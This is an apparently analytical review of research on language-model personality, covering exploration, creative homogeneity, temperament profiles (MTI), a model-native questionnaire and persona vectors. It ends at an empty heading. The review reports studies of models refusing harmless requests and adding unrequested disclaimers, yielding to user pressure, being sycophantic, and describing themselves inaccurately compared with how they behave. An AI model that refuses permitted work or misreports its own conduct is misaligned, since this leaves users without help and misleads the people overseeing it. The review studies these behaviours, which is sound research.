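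*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on a worse option unless the prompt told them to explore. Developers can also train models to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that imitating expert play and reinforcement learning both improved models' performance on such games. A curious person explores without being told to, so exploration that appears only on request is better evidence of ability than of curiosity.

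Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it are also different skills. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested them separately with four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players pressed buttons between 2 and 15 times, without reward, and then had to identify the 90% button. Perfect play would have succeeded 67.8% of the time. People succeeded about 61% of the time, about as often as the best models, but every model chose its evidence less well than people did. Extended reasoning raised models' success rate by 10.9 percentage points through better conclusions, but by only 3.0 points through better choices of evidence.

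This doesn't show that the models lacked curiosity, because the best strategy in this game was to keep pressing the button that already looked most likely to be the odd one. A player who preferred the least familiar button would also have done badly.

Molinaro, August and colleagues came closer to testing curiosity in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026). On each of 144 turns, 175 people chose which of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe. They earned nothing extra for learning recipes and didn't know a test would follow. They succeeded in brewing their chosen potion on 40% of turns, and on the test they got 64% of the recipes for these potions right.

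GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test. Both models tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, while Gemini 2.5 Pro explored widely and was nearly perfect on the test. People differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did.

A model might repeat a known recipe because it treats successful brewing as the goal of the game, so repetition doesn't prove a lack of interest. Greater skill may also lead to more repetition. Gemini rotated through the potions even more when it reasoned step by step, and Molinaro and colleagues suggest that it may have found the recipes sooner and so had more turns left for practice.

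People also look for discoveries that lead to further discoveries. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. People balanced uncertainty against empowerment, meaning how many further combinations an element would open up. Most models relied mainly on uncertainty and did worse than people, although OpenAI's o1 did better. Models therefore don't generally avoid the unknown. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, apart from a check with GPT-5.4 in the potion study, and newer systems may explore better.

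### Questions in conversation

Chatbots ask questions, as curious people do, but often for other reasons. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) classified the questions that assistants asked in four collections of conversations. They counted a question as curiosity-oriented if it sought an explanation, an assumption or an alternative, such as "What problem does it solve?" Between 17% and 28% of the questions qualified. Many of the others asked for details of the task or kept the conversation going, as in "Would you like me to continue?"

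These figures are shares of the questions asked, so they don't show how often assistants ask questions. One of the four collections contains assistant replies written by people, and the others include many old models. Curiosity-oriented questions made up a larger share of the questions from GPT-4 and Claude models than from some small open models, but the users and subjects also differed.

Borah and colleagues use "curiosity" for observable behaviour and make no claim about a model's inner state. Their categories include questions a good teacher would ask. A tutor who asks "What assumptions are you making?" may already know the answer and want the student to find it.

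A stricter test would check whether a model gives something up to get an answer it doesn't need. Suppose an agent with a limited number of searches is correcting the layout of a bakery's accounts and notices a day when sales tripled. It doesn't need to know why to fix the layout. If it still uses a search to find out, and reliably does so for odd facts but not for ordinary ones, something like a bonus for uncertainty is influencing its choices.

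### Similar ideas from different models

Psychologists often test imagination with the Alternate Uses Task, in which people list unusual uses for a common object such as a shoe. An answer is original only if few others give it, so a model's imagination is hard to judge from one reply. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and many models and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did.

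*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) described the same pattern in the answers of more than 70 models to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) criticised this evidence because the original researchers had no human answers for comparison and treated replies as alike even at levels of similarity that replies with different ideas often reach. Time also produced some of the least varied replies among the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

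They asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. The other answers included many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. We don't know how many people would have chosen a river, so Wenger and Kenett's comparison with people is better evidence that models are unusually alike.

Different companies' models may be becoming more similar in their answers. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The study converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between vectors from different companies' models. A distance of 0 means that two vectors point in the same direction. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models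 to below 0.40 among the latest. On everyday open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study treated each list of uses as a single text, so some of the fall on that task could come from lists becoming more alike in length or layout.

Models asked to write as people from different groups also vary less than those people do. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted online with questions that models wrote in the role of someone from each country. On measures of style, the standard deviation was 0.0785 for the human questions and 0.029 for the models' questions.

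These results point more to a habit of choosing the most expected answer than to an inability to produce others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas stayed similar and focused heavily on digital technology. A user can therefore find a model's answer imaginative even though most other models would have given nearly the same one.

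### Aesthetic chills

Exploration and variety don't show whether a model is moved by anything. In people, one of the best signs of openness is a bodily response to art. One NEO-PI-R item describes feeling "a chill or wave of excitement" at poetry or visual art (quoted in Silvia, 2011). In 50 of 51 cultures, people who agreed with this item scored higher on openness. Across the whole sample, no other openness item was more closely related to the total score.

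Williams (2018) describes aesthetic chills as activation of the sympathetic nervous system, accompanied by goosebumps or hair standing on end. The same system prepares the body for action. Chills are also partly genetic. In a study described in *Research Reveals Genetic Roots of Aesthetic Chills* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026), family-linked factors explained about 30% of the differences in how people experience them. Common genetic variants accounted for about a quarter of that 30%.

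A language model has no skin or sympathetic nervous system, so nothing in it corresponds to the chill. If a model marks "agree", it is either answering as a human character or using "chill" figuratively. The "wave of excitement" might refer to a functional emotion, but then the item combines two different experiences, and the model could have only one of them.

The chills item is only one of the 48 openness items in the NEO-PI-R, and deleting it doesn't remove anything essential to the trait. About half of people say they never get such chills, and no one concludes from this that they lack openness. According to Bignardi (2022), some studies link the chills more closely to the emotional and aesthetic side of openness, and others to its cognitive side.

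Dropping the chills item also removes a way to check what people say about themselves, which is the greater loss. Bignardi also reports that open people have more chills on both physiological measures and self-reports. If someone says a string quartet gives them goosebumps, a researcher can play it and look at their arm. The remaining art items, such as "Believe in the importance of art", measure opinions, and a model could agree with them because its training text contains a lot of praise for art. Without the chills item, an openness score depends more on opinions and intellect and less on being moved.

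The emotion patterns that Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 might provide a partial substitute. Researchers could give a model a famous poem and a plain prose summary of it, then compare how strongly each activates the patterns for emotions such as awe. They would also need to test unfamiliar poems, because a model's training data contains many tributes to the famous ones. If the poem and its summary activated the patterns equally, the patterns would be responding to the subject rather than the writing.

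## Temperament: whether trained weights can stand in for biology

Some people get goosebumps from music more readily than others, and genes account for part of the difference. Psychologists call such differences temperament when they appear early in life and come from a person's constitution, the lasting make-up of the body and nervous system. They disagree about which of the Big Five traits are temperament and which are learned, and the genetic evidence gives little reason to divide the traits this way. If the division held, one might expect a language model to lack the temperament traits but be able to acquire the learned ones. Jeong (2026) also proposes in *MTI* that a model's architecture and trained weights can count as its constitution.

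### Theories of temperament

In 1956 Alexander Thomas and Stella Chess began following more than 130 New York children from infancy. They rated nine features of behaviour, including activity, regularity of sleep and hunger, intensity of reaction and willingness to approach new things. They thought of temperament as the "how" of behaviour. For example, two babies may both dislike mashed carrot, but one screams and the other turns her head.

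Mary Rothbart defined temperament as constitutionally based differences in reactivity and self-regulation. Reactivity is how quickly and strongly a child's emotions, movements and attention respond, and self-regulation strengthens or dampens the response. She found three broad dimensions in young children: surgency (lively, eager approach), negative affectivity (fear, anger and sadness) and effortful control. A four-year-old who waits for permission to open a present is using effortful control, which develops mostly after infancy.

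The Polish psychologist Jan Strelau limited temperament to the energy and tempo of behaviour. In a political argument, temperament affects how long people can keep going and how fast they talk, but not which party they support. His questionnaire measures endurance, activity, briskness, emotional reactivity, sensitivity to faint stimuli, and perseveration, the tendency of a reaction to outlast its cause.

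Robert Cloninger's 1993 theory divides personality into temperament and character. Temperament consists of inherited, automatic responses, such as avoiding harm or seeking novelty. Character consists of self-directedness, cooperativeness and self-transcendence (a sense of being part of something larger), which he thought people develop largely by learning about themselves and the world. Later twin studies found that the character traits are also substantially heritable, which undermines the division.

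None of these theories started from the Big Five, so the matches in the table are approximate.

| Theory | Big Five traits that fit its idea of temperament | Traits that fit less well |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Chess | Extraversion, neuroticism, the persistent side of conscientiousness | Agreeableness, openness |
| Rothbart | Extraversion, neuroticism, conscientiousness (through effortful control) | Agreeableness and openness, though she found related dimensions in adults |
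| Strelau | Extraversion, neuroticism | The other three, which mostly concern the content of behaviour |
| Cloninger | Neuroticism, extraversion, the persistent side of conscientiousness | Agreeableness and the rest of conscientiousness, which resemble character; openness is mixed |

Extraversion and neuroticism count as temperament in all four theories, and they are also the two traits with the most questionnaire items about feelings.

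Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who developed the NEO questionnaires, rejected any such division. In their Five-Factor Theory, all five traits are "basic tendencies" with a biological basis. Experience affects only what people build on these tendencies, such as habits, skills and attitudes. A librarian's orderliness would be a basic tendency, while her cataloguing system would be learned. They pointed out that the traits are heritable, adults' scores are fairly stable, and similar traits appear in many cultures.

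The strict version of the theory, in which experience doesn't change the traits themselves, is probably wrong. In 2017 Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 studies of therapy and other interventions. On average, traits changed by about a third of a standard deviation over about 24 weeks, and neuroticism changed most. But the claim that all five traits have biological roots has held up much better.

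### How heritable each trait is

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić (2017), in *Heritability of Personality*, stress that it describes a population, not an individual. For example, genes direct the growth of every hand, but the number of fingers people have is barely heritable because most people with fewer than ten lost fingers in accidents.

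Twins provide the usual estimate. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, the following holds roughly:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Jang, Livesley and Vernon (1996), in *Heritability of the big five personality dimensions and their facets*, studied 123 identical and 127 fraternal twin pairs. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was 0.47 for identical twins and 0.23 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.48. The table shows their estimate for each trait beside the DNA-based estimate from Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues (2024), in *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*. The DNA-based estimates come from American military veterans and are much lower, partly because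 they count only the effects of common genetic variants.

| Trait | Twin estimate | Common variants only |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 41% | 6.6% |
| Extraversion | 53% | 7.1% |
| Openness | 61% | 4.8% |
| Agreeableness | 41% | 4.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 44% | 4.7% |

In the twin study, agreeableness was as heritable as neuroticism, and conscientiousness slightly more so. Small gaps between such figures mean little. For example, *The genetics of neuroticism* cites an analysis of 29,496 twin pairs that put the heritability of neuroticism at 48%, compared with 41% in the twin study. The meta-analysis *Heritability of personality* (2015) combined results from more than 100,000 people and found an average heritability of 40%, with 47% in twin studies and 22% in studies of families and adoptions. Bratko and colleagues report that a formal test in that meta-analysis found no evidence that some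 traits are more heritable than others.

The DNA results partly qualify this. Heritability estimates were higher for extraversion and neuroticism than for the other three traits, by more than the margin of error, but the gaps are at most three percentage points and the order isn't consistent across studies. Power and Pluess (2015), in *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, used the DNA of 5,011 adults and found heritability of 21% for openness, 15% for neuroticism and no significant heritability for extraversion.

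Conscientiousness is about as heritable as neuroticism, so the Big Five don't divide into biological traits that models lack and behavioural traits that they could have.

### A temperament profile for AI agents

Jeong argues that the concept of temperament fits language models better than that of personality. A model's tendencies are in place by the end of training, as a baby's temperament supposedly is at birth. Its architecture and weights are "constitutional", meaning part of its structure. Models also visibly differ in how they react to pressure and changed circumstances, which is what temperament researchers study in children.

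The profile, the Model Temperament Index (MTI), has four axes. Scripts score the answers by rules such as counting words, with no human raters.

| Axis | What it measures | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | Change in answers when the wording, setting or framing of a request changes but the task does not | Average of the change in keywords and the change in length between paired answers |
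| Compliance | Giving way to a user who disagrees | Share of scenarios in which the model reverses its position during five rounds of pressure |
| Sociality | Attention to people that nobody asked for | Share of social words in the reply to an emotional version of a request, minus their share in the reply to a neutral version |
| Resilience | Keeping up quality under stress | Quality under stress divided by quality without it, averaged over three kinds of stress |

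Jeong tested ten small open models at a temperature of 0, with no custom instructions. Nine had been post-trained, and the tenth was the base version of Llama 3.1.

| Model | Reactivity | Compliance | Sociality | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
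| Qwen3 8B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

Resilience is the ratio of an answer's quality under stress to its quality on a simple task. An answer that earns 6 points on a simple task and 1 point when the request is overloaded with complications scores 1/6, or 0.167, which is what the base version of Llama scored under overload. The other two kinds of stress are contradictory information and false premises, such as a request to analyse the economic effects of Seoul no longer being South Korea's capital.

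| Kind of stress | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | 0.167 | 0.944 |
| Contradictory information | 0.450 | 0.943 |
| False premises | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| Resilience (average) | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The base model handled overload badly but had a perfect score of 1 on false premises. Jeong's explanation is that post-training teaches a model to engage with whatever a user writes, including false claims. There is a simpler possible explanation. The score is a ratio, so a model whose answers are equally poor with and without the false premise also scores 1. Jeong acknowledges that the overload score may partly reflect capability.

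The other axes have problems too. The published reactivity scores match the change in length alone, not the average that the paper describes. For Phi-4-mini, that average would be 0.30 instead of the published 0.44. The list of social words includes "team" and "morale", and one of the emotional requests mentions an exhausted team with low morale, so a model could raise its sociality score just by repeating that request.

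Compliance produced the widest range of scores. Gemma 2 gave up its position in every scenario but scored 0.93 on false premises. Qwen3 never gave way, yet had the lowest score on false premises, 0.81. Jeong concludes that yielding on opinions and accepting false facts are separate tendencies, which would matter to anyone choosing a model that resists manipulation. Jeong's example of an opinion is about the productivity of remote work. However, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), which takes its behavioural scores from MTI, describes a test with ten scenarios in which the user insists on a wrong answer to a factual question. If that description is right, the contrast isn't between opinions and facts.

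Jeong also reports that the four axes are largely independent, because no two had a correlation beyond ±0.41 across the nine post-trained models. Nine models are too few to establish this, since an observed correlation of −0.41 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value from about −0.84 to 0.35.

### Weights as a constitution

Post-training can change a model's traits quickly, which is one difficulty for the analogy between trained weights and biology. In the Llama pair, it moved reactivity, compliance and resilience by 0.4 to 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1. Soligo and colleagues nearly eliminated Gemma's outbursts of distress by training it on 280 pairs of replies, a much bigger change than people usually achieve in months of therapy.

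Jeong replies in effect that post-training helps form the constitution because it changes the weights, which stay fixed once the model is in use. That is consistent, but it defines the constitution as whatever the model is like at release. By the same reasoning, everything a person had learned by the age of eighteen would be constitutional, including table manners. Sociality hardly changed in the Llama pair, so Jeong suggests that pre-training may set it. If sociality were as stable across many models, it would be a better candidate for temperament than the other three axes, but one pair of models and a word count are weak evidence.

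Weights also differ from genes in how closely their copies resemble each other. Identical twins have the same genes, yet their trait scores correlated at only about 0.47 in the study by Jang and colleagues. Two copies of a model that receive the same text at a temperature of 0 should give essentially the same answer. Jeong treats the individual as the weights plus their configuration (prompt, tools and history), so copies with different prompts are different agents. But differences between those agents can't come from their constitution, because they have the same weights.

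How much the weights seem to matter therefore depends on which agents one compares. The weights would explain none of the differences among a thousand copies of one model with different prompts, just as genes explain few of the differences in how many fingers people have. They would explain nearly all the differences among ten models with the same minimal prompt. The MTI study made only this second kind of comparison, and Jeong leaves the effect of prompts to later work.

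Earlier experiments described in Jeong's *Model Medicine* (2026) varied both the model and the role its prompt gave it. Agents traded and negotiated in a simulated economy, and some ran out of resources and died. Mistral agents survived 95% of the time as citizens and 15% as merchants, while Claude Haiku agents did about equally well in any role. This gives some support to the analogy between weights and biology, because how easily a role changes a model's behaviour may itself be a lasting property of the weights. A single profile taken without a role would also describe Haiku much better than Mistral.

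Jeong cites the lack of development after release as a reason to speak of temperament rather than personality. But children's temperament does develop, as effortful control does during the preschool years, so fixed weights are more rigid than any human temperament. The text around the weights can change. Jeong describes an agent with a file that set out its own personality. The file changed 14 times over 30 days, while the weights stayed the same. The agent made 12 of the changes itself, including removing the phrase "eager to please". In Cloninger's terms, this looks more like character than temperament, since the agent revised a description of itself.

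Trained weights can stand in for a human constitution in one respect, because they give a model a characteristic way of responding across millions of separate conversations. But a human constitution also includes bodily arousal and fatigue, which models lack and which Strelau's theory of temperament is largely about. A low resilience score shows that a model's answers got worse, but not whether anything inside it resembled strain.

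### How much models differ in a stable way

A temperament profile is useful only if models differ from one another in lasting ways, which the studies of Big Five questionnaires put in doubt. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such differences in judgements of single words. Ten open models, most with 20 billion weights or more, rated up to about 107,000 words on 14 scales, including how pleasant, exciting, funny or masculine each word is. Each model rated each word five times, for 74.9 million ratings in all. The researchers split every rating into parts:

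rating = overall average + word + model + (word × model) + noise

The word part is what the models' ratings have in common. The model part is response bias. The word × model part is idiosyncrasy, which is how far one model's rating of one word differs from the others' after allowing for that bias. Suppose the models on average rate "nurse" 3 on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine), and one model usually rates words half a point higher than the rest. Its expected rating for "nurse" is 3.5. If it consistently answers 2, its idiosyncrasy for "nurse" is −1.5.

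On average, agreement about words accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Bias and noise made up the remaining 51%. In simulated data with no idiosyncrasy, the estimate for idiosyncrasy was less than 0.04%, so chance can't explain the 16.9%.

| Scale | Share of variance due to idiosyncrasy |
|---|---|
| Gender association | 34.0% |
| Arousal (exciting or calm) | 22.6% |
| Five senses, average | 14.3% |
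| Valence (pleasant or unpleasant) | 4.8% |

A model's idiosyncrasies on 13 scales also predicted its idiosyncrasies on the fourteenth, 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' idiosyncrasies did. Models therefore have stable differences that aren't response bias, which answers part of the objection that they are too alike to have traits. But all five repetitions used the same prompt, so this pattern might look different with other wording. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether it predicts anything a model does besides rating words.

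Idiosyncrasy in this sense differs from temperament. A person who finds nearly everything exciting has an excitable temperament, but if a model rated nearly every word as exciting, this analysis would count that as bias. The analysis can't distinguish general excitability from a habit of choosing numbers at one end of the scale. To tell them apart, the models would also have to rate the same words on a reversed scale, much as Meyer and colleagues compared forward and reverse items.

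The ratings don't require feeling either. The arousal prompt asked models how they "felt while reading each word", and they all gave numbers. Their ratings largely agreed on which words are pleasant but differed much more on which are exciting. Similarly, Hollowell found a clear pleasant–unpleasant dimension inside Gemma but only weak evidence for arousal. It may be easier to learn from text that a funeral is unpleasant than how much it stirs people up.

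## Trait dimensions derived from the behaviour of models

Language models differ in stable ways, but these differences may not match the dimensions of human temperament or the Big Five, which came from words people use to describe each other. To find dimensions that suit models, a researcher can start with their behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The researcher scores many models on each behaviour, uses factor analysis to find which behaviours vary together, and checks whether the same groups appear in new data.

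### How factor analysis finds a dimension

Suppose a researcher sends four models the same ten slightly risky requests and counts how many of each model's replies show each of four behaviours.

| Model | Offers more help | Opens with a preamble | Refuses part of the request | Warns of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

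Models that offer more help also tend to write preambles, with a correlation of 0.6. Refusals and warnings also correlate at 0.6, while the other four correlations are only 0.2 or −0.2. Factor analysis explains such a pattern by supposing that a few hidden factors drive the behaviours. A behaviour's loading on a factor is the strength of the relation between them. If there are two factors and they are independent of each other, two behaviours should correlate as follows:

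correlation = (product of their loadings on factor 1) + (product of their loadings on factor 2)

A computer searches for the loadings that come closest to the observed correlations. For the four models, it finds these:

| Behaviour | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offers more help | 0.77 | 0 |
| Opens with a preamble | 0.77 | 0 |
| Refuses part of the request | 0 | 0.77 |
| Warns of risks | 0 | 0.77 |

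For offers and preambles, the formula gives 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.6, which matches the data. For offers and refusals it gives 0, so it doesn't explain the observed 0.2. The researcher might call factor 1 "wordiness" and factor 2 "caution", but those names are interpretations. A third factor would explain some of the remainder, though with only four models the remainder could easily be chance.

The researcher therefore repeats the analysis with new data and compares the loadings. The usual measure of whether two factors match is Tucker congruence:

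φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Here a and b are a behaviour's loadings in the two analyses, and Σ is the sum over all behaviours. If the new loadings on factor 1 are 0.70, 0.80, 0.10 and 0, φ is 0.99. If they are 0.70, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.10, φ is 0.67, and "wordiness" would be a poor name for the factor because refusals now load on it more heavily than preambles do. By convention, two factors count as the same if φ is 0.95 or more.

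### A questionnaire written for models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to derive trait dimensions from the behaviour of language models. Contreras listed twelve kinds of behaviour that earlier research had found to vary between models, including flattery, needless refusals, hedging and apologising, and wrote 25 questionnaire items for each. Of the 300 items, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses. Contreras wrote the statements about conduct and avoided phrases such as "I feel" and words such as "enjoy".

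In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras ran the factor analysis on the first 15 rounds of answers to the 240 statements, then repeated it on the other 15. He kept the 100 statements that loaded clearly on one of five factors.

| Factor | Items | How a high-scoring model describes itself | Cronbach's alpha | Tucker congruence |
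|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user, structures its answers, engages | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Deference | 26 | Stays within the request, withholds its own judgement | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Guardedness | 16 | Refuses ambiguous requests, is cautious | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Boldness | 10 | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.94 | 0.96 |

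These figures are excellent, but both halves of the data came from the same 25 models. They show that the factors recur when the same models answer again, which is easier than recurring in new models. Contreras came closer to testing new models by leaving out one developer at a time. Each time, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on their original factor. But when he left out OpenAI's four models, the congruence of the verbosity factor fell to 0.61, so that factor depends heavily on OpenAI's models.

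Twenty-five models are also very few for an analysis of 240 statements, and the five factors explained only 31% of the variance in the answers. The five-factor structure scored 0.65 on an index of how well it reproduces the correlations, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9. Contreras notes that broad personality questionnaires often score poorly on this index, and a version with 30 items reached 0.81. The rule he had planned to use gave 19 factors, most of them small, so he chose five partly by judgement, after comparing solutions with five to nine. Models probably describe themselves along something like these dimensions, but another set of models could well produce a different list.

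The same models also took a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. None of the 25 correlations between the five new factors and the Big Five remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With so few models, however, a correlation had to reach about 0.59 to remain significant, and several were between 0.4 and 0.53, so the factors may not be independent of the Big Five. The largest correlation was between boldness and extraversion. Contreras scored extraversion only from forward-keyed items, and most of the boldness items are also keyed in one direction, so a tendency to choose high numbers could have produced part of that correlation.

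### Testing the answers against behaviour

Contreras then checked whether the models' behaviour matched their self-reports. He wrote 20 casual requests, four for each factor. One was for restaurant recommendations, which allows a bold model to state an opinion but doesn't require one. Each model answered every request five times, for 2,500 replies in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on all five factors, and three AI judges (versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini) rated all of them, except that no judge rated models from its own company.

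| Factor | Correlation between human and AI ratings | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Deference | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well about which models were cautious, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to those judgements. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, and people rated it much more guarded than average.

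Noise in the human ratings could hide a real link, so Contreras calculated how large a correlation the data could have shown:

largest observable correlation = √(reliability of the self-reports × reliability of the ratings)

For guardedness the limit is √(0.98 × 0.62), or about 0.78, so the observed correlation of −0.14 is a clear failure. For verbosity the ratings were much less reliable and the limit is about 0.55, so the observed 0.40 is roughly 70% of the maximum. That result is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer replies (0.12), though they made more unrequested offers of help (0.35).

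The failure counts against the questionnaire more than against the behaviours. Two independent groups of raters agreed about which models were cautious, so the models do differ in caution. The questionnaire's items describe things every chatbot does, so the failure can't be blamed on items about parties and belongings, as it can with a Big Five questionnaire. The result fits Han and colleagues' conclusion that post-training changes how models describe themselves more than how they act. The answers also depended on the format. Models that scored high on the statements about a kind of behaviour did not tend to score high on the situations about it, with an average correlation of −0.07.

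The choice of requests may partly explain why guardedness showed no positive correlation with self-report across all the requests. On the four that Contreras wrote to bring out guardedness, the correlation was 0.35, although each model had only a handful of human ratings on those requests, so the result could be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation across all the requests, but it disappeared when he corrected a scoring error.

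For responsiveness, models' self-descriptions agreed much better with the AI ratings than with the human ones, and differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap. Models trained in similar ways may share a standard for how a helpful assistant sounds and apply it to each other's replies. A company that checked its questionnaire only against AI judges would therefore overestimate how well the responsiveness scale works.

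Contreras's five factors are therefore dimensions of how models describe their behaviour. A factor analysis of their replies could show whether the behaviour itself divides differently. *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* came closer to this by using ratings of 400 interview-like conversations with various models on a list of adjectives for human traits. The five factors were antagonism, spirit, conscientiousness, negative introversion and simple-mindedness. Only conscientiousness keeps a Big Five name, and simple-mindedness may just be low ability. A list of human adjectives is also unlikely to reveal a dimension such as needless refusal, for which people have no everyday word. Jeong also scored behaviour, but on temperament axes he chose in advance.

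### How people describe voice assistants and chatbots

Before modern chatbots existed, researchers looked for the personality dimensions of machines by asking users. They borrowed the method behind the Big Five, which assumes that people invent words for the differences they notice. In *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (2020), Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues collected adjectives for voice assistants from a survey of 135 people, a laboratory session with 30 more, and 30,000 app reviews. They added a standard list of adjectives for human personality and removed synonyms, which left 349 words. Then 744 people rated Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant on every word, and a factor analysis produced ten dimensions.

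| Dimension | Typical adjectives |
|---|---|
| Confrontational | Abusive, deceitful, combative |
| Dysfunctional | Lazy, moody, inoperable |
| Serviceable | Informative, capable, accurate |
| Unstable | Nervous, grumpy, temperamental |
| Approachable | Peaceful, easy-going, gentle |
| Social-entertaining | Humorous, playful, cheerful |
| Social-inclined | Agreeable, willing, kind |
| Social-assisting | Pragmatic, diplomatic, vigilant |
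| Self-conscious | Assertive, creative, introspective |
| Artificial | Synthetic, robotic, fake |

The ten dimensions don't match the Big Five. Words for agreeableness appear in several of them, and words for emotional trouble are grouped with words for technical trouble, so a "fearful" assistant and an "inoperable" one both count as dysfunctional. Bad temper and technical faults may feel much the same to a user whose speaker keeps playing the wrong song.

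But each person rated only one of three assistants, so most of the variation must have come from people's differing opinions of the same product. Somebody who hates Alexa will call it both clumsy and deceitful, which makes those words correlate even if the assistant is neither. Völkel and colleagues point out that most of their dimensions are either clearly desirable or clearly undesirable. Their list describes well what people notice in a voice assistant, but it is weak evidence about how assistants differ.

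In 2024, Kovačević, Holz and Groß had 86 people talk to a chatbot based on GPT-3 for three weeks and collected 147 words these users chose to describe its personality. Another 425 people rated the words. The resulting factors partly matched human personality models. They also differed from the factors for voice assistants, whose users had cared more about whether the assistant worked. Better conversation had changed what people noticed. A taxonomy built from users' impressions may therefore need replacing whenever the technology changes, whereas one built from counts of refusals would keep its meaning even if every model's score changed.

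### Persona vectors

Other researchers look for dimensions in a model's activations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which work much like the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main examples were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait in some replies and its opposite in others, and then subtract:

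v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for sycophantic replies and (1, 1) for frank ones, v would be (2, 0). Researchers can use v to make the model more or less sycophantic. They can also track how far the activations move along v, which may reveal that new training has accidentally changed a trait.

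Persona vectors can control a trait but can't discover one, because the researcher has to name it first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes later work that extracted ten vectors for the Big Five, one for each end of each trait. This shows that a model can represent neurotic and calm characters, but not that models differ in neuroticism.

### The assistant axis

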